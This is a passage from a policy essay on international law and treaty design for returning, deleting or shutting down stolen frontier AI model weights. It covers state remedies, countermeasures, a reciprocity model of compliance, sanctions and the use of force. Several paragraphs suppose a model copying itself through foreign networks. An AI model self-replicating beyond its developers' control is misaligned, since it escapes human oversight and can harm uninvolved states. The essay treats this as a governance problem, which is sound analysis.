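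A state that breaks international law owes remedies that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. It must stop a continuing violation (cessation). It must also restore the situation that existed before (restitution), unless that is impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit. It must pay compensation for any damage that restitution doesn't repair. Deleting a model would be a form of cessation if keeping it was unlawful. Restitution comes close to reversion, but B couldn't make its engineers forget what they had learned from the weights, so it might have to pay compensation for that knowledge.

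All this depends on B having broken a rule, and international law has no general ban on spying. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That promise was not legally binding, and it doesn't cover theft for military purposes. If B's intelligence service steals a frontier model, B may therefore owe A nothing under general international law.

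A treaty could close this gap. If B had promised to delete such copies, keeping one would breach the treaty no matter how B had obtained it, and the ordinary remedies would apply.

State A could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that an injured state may use to make the other state comply. A would first have to call on B to delete the model and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. It could then suspend an agreement, such as one on sharing data. Countermeasures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. A could also refuse visas or export licences for chips. Such refusals usually break no obligation, so they don't need to be justified as countermeasures.

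An obvious countermeasure would be for A to stop returning B's stolen models. That would be reasonable between two companies' home countries, but reckless if the model was copying itself. A treaty should probably forbid members from suspending their duty to shut down a dangerous model, because the danger could spread to countries that had done nothing wrong.

A court could rule on such a dispute only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made such an acceptance, so the treaty would need its own clause on disputes. The MIRI agreement leaves disputes to its executive council, where the accused state may have a veto.

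### Do these rules bind states in cyberspace?

Governments have agreed at the United Nations that international law applies to what states do with computers. They disagree about which rules it contains. A 2015 UN report states that countries should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed using computers, but lists this as a voluntary norm.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel expressed doubts in 2020 and 2021. The American government wrote that it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states felt legally bound, to support a general obligation. This position is awkward for the United States because it has the most valuable models to lose. If a copy of Claude turned up on a server in a country that took the same view, and the United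 States asked for it to be returned or shut down, that country could quote the American statement in reply.

States also disagree about whether A may break into B's computers and delete the copy. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that no rule protected a state's sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in its affairs. On that view, quietly erasing one stolen file might be lawful. France holds that breaking into a computer system on another state's territory can violate its sovereignty, so A would need a justification, such as a lawful countermeasure.

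The doubts concern customary law, which comes from what states do and believe they must do. They would matter less under a treaty, because a state that had ratified one requiring it to freeze and delete stolen models couldn't deny having that duty, though it could still dispute the facts.

### When keeping the model pays

No world police force would make B comply, so the treaty has to make compliance worth B's while. Suppose B finds a stolen model on its territory. Keeping it brings a one-time gain of G. Returning or deleting it preserves B's good standing, and other members will then help B when it needs help. That help is worth b a year. The government values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, so next year's help is worth δb today, the following year's is worth δ²b, and so on:

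δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb / (1 − δ)

B does better by complying if the gain is no larger than this sum:

G ≤ δb / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, the limit is 9b. For example, if help from other members is worth $200 million a year to B, B should give up any model from which it would gain less than $1.8 billion.

The result assumes that the others are certain to find out and never help B again. Relaxing these assumptions lowers the limit considerably:

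| Assumption changed | Largest gain B would give up |
|---|---|
| None (δ = 0.9) | 9b |
| The others resume their help after three years | 2.4b |
| There is only a 30 per cent chance that anyone finds out | 2.7b |
| The treaty has only one more year to run | 0.9b |
| The government values next year half as much as this one (δ = 0.5) | 1b |

The last two rows are relevant to the AI drafts. Under a fixed five-year term like the one Finke recommends for training limits, members would have less incentive to comply as the end approached, unless they expected to renew. A government that believed AI would soon decide the balance of power might also care little about favours ten years from now. Finke considers reputation the main reason for great powers to comply, but adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each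 other, which is uncertain.

The biggest problem is that b is close to zero for a country with no frontier developer. A country needs help with a return only if it has models that someone might steal, so such a country has almost no chance of making a request, and any gain at all is a reason to keep another country's model. By contrast, if the United States has a 10 per cent chance each year of needing help, and regaining control of a model is worth $2 billion to it, its b is $200 million. A country with no frontier developer might need help if a foreign model copied itself into its networks, but the state of origin would probably want to provide that anyway.

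Countries with the least to gain from reciprocity could also be likely hosts of stolen systems. A thief who wants to rent servers will look for a country with plenty of data centres, and many such countries have no frontier developer.

G is often smaller than the cost of training suggests, because open-weight models soon catch up with a stolen one. But the stolen model could be worth much more to a state that used the time before they caught up to improve its own models.

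### Sanctions, shared access and shared danger

Sanctions change the calculation by adding a cost for keeping the model. If they cost B an amount s each year, the condition becomes:

G ≤ δ(b + s) / (1 − δ)

For a country with b = 0 and a gain of $1 billion, sanctions would have to cost it at least $111 million a year when δ is 0.9, and it would have to believe that they would last. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, which is why threats of sanctions are often not carried out. The United States has seldom gone beyond diplomacy against countries that fail to return abducted children.

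The most relevant sanction is probably the loss of access to AI chips. Under the MIRI agreement, members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that hadn't joined. Those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could cut off this access too. Scholefield and colleagues describe a milder proposal by Trager and others. An international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

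These measures would also disadvantage states that stay outside a treaty on return. A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined, and a thief may need only one such state as a haven. But smugglers can evade chip restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which is far more than it takes to run one stolen model.

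Members could instead offer shared access as a reward for compliance, such as cheap use of frontier models through their developers' services. States would then have more to lose by breaking the treaty, because keeping a stolen model would end their access. The access would also lower G, since a state could already use a similar model legally. Every member in good standing would have to get the offer, or states would learn that they could get a discount by harbouring a stolen model. After the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026, states would also want assurance that access would last.

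Compliance is most likely when the model endangers both states. If a model is copying itself through B's hospitals and banks, B wants it shut down whether or not other states would do the same in return. The expected damage may exceed the gain from keeping the model, in which case B would comply even with b = 0. The incentive is weaker if B thinks its engineers can contain the model, or if the model attacks only foreigners. A duty to shut down self-copying models therefore seems easier to enforce than a duty to delete stolen ones, at least until a government decides that the self-copying model is useful.

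### Should states be allowed to use force?

Scher and colleagues argue that protective actions are justified because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, acting only after an attack would be too late, and a state that knows others will act is less likely to try building it. They also argue that governments already take such actions without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Including protective actions in a treaty at least allows it to limit them, for example by banning the annexation of territory.

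The legal objections to using force are serious. The UN Charter allows force with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous model is far from an imminent attack. Treaty members could agree not to retaliate against each other, but they couldn't consent on behalf of a state outside the treaty. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission after the explosions, partly to secure evidence, and the court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

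The safeguards in the MIRI agreement are also weaker than they look, because the executive council that would review each protective action decides by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, it could block a finding against itself.

Force may also fail to eliminate a stolen model. A missile can destroy chips, which take years to replace, but a copy of the weights may be on a drive in another building. The attacker would be relying on secret intelligence about which server held the model, and on a fingerprint match that no court had tested. A cyber operation to erase the file would do less harm, but it could also miss hidden copies, and the host state might mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

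The case for force is therefore strongest when a model is about to cause a catastrophe and its host state refuses to act. Using force over an ordinary commercial theft would be illegal and disproportionate, and would probably fail to recover control of the weights.

### Would rivals sign?

Rivals have accepted strict limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections and large cuts in their nuclear forces while each regarded the other as its main enemy. A duty to return stolen models would be much less restrictive because it wouldn't slow anyone's research, so it might be acceptable to an American president who has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

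China also has more to protect than it once did. Its draft export catalogue suggests that the government wants to keep some large language models in the country. The more closed models Chinese companies have, the more China would gain from other states' help in returning or shutting down models moved abroad without authorisation. Many of its best models are currently open-weight, so it would need less of that help now.

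The United States and China would still gain unequally from a treaty. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A stolen American model would then be worth a lot to China, and more than a stolen Chinese model would be worth to the United States. Distillation also makes agreement harder. American officials regard it as the main problem, so a treaty that doesn't cover it might disappoint them, but China is very unlikely to sign one that treats it as theft.

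A state may also sign a treaty and then break it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and kept a secret weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. This is a worrying precedent for AI because model weights, like germs, take up little space and can be multiplied from a single sample. The convention has no inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did have inspections and was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

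Some treaties have many members but lack the countries whose membership matters most. No country with nuclear weapons has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example. A convention on returning AI models could likewise attract dozens of countries that have no frontier models, but neither of the two countries that have the most.

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China weren't worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, but expect this to change once leaders understand the risks. A narrower treaty needn't wait for that change. The United States and its allies could begin with a treaty that covers only thefts by private people, and China might join later if it had models of its own to recover. Neither side is likely to promise that its intelligence services will hand over what they have stolen, so demanding this at the start might keep out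 the states whose help matters most.
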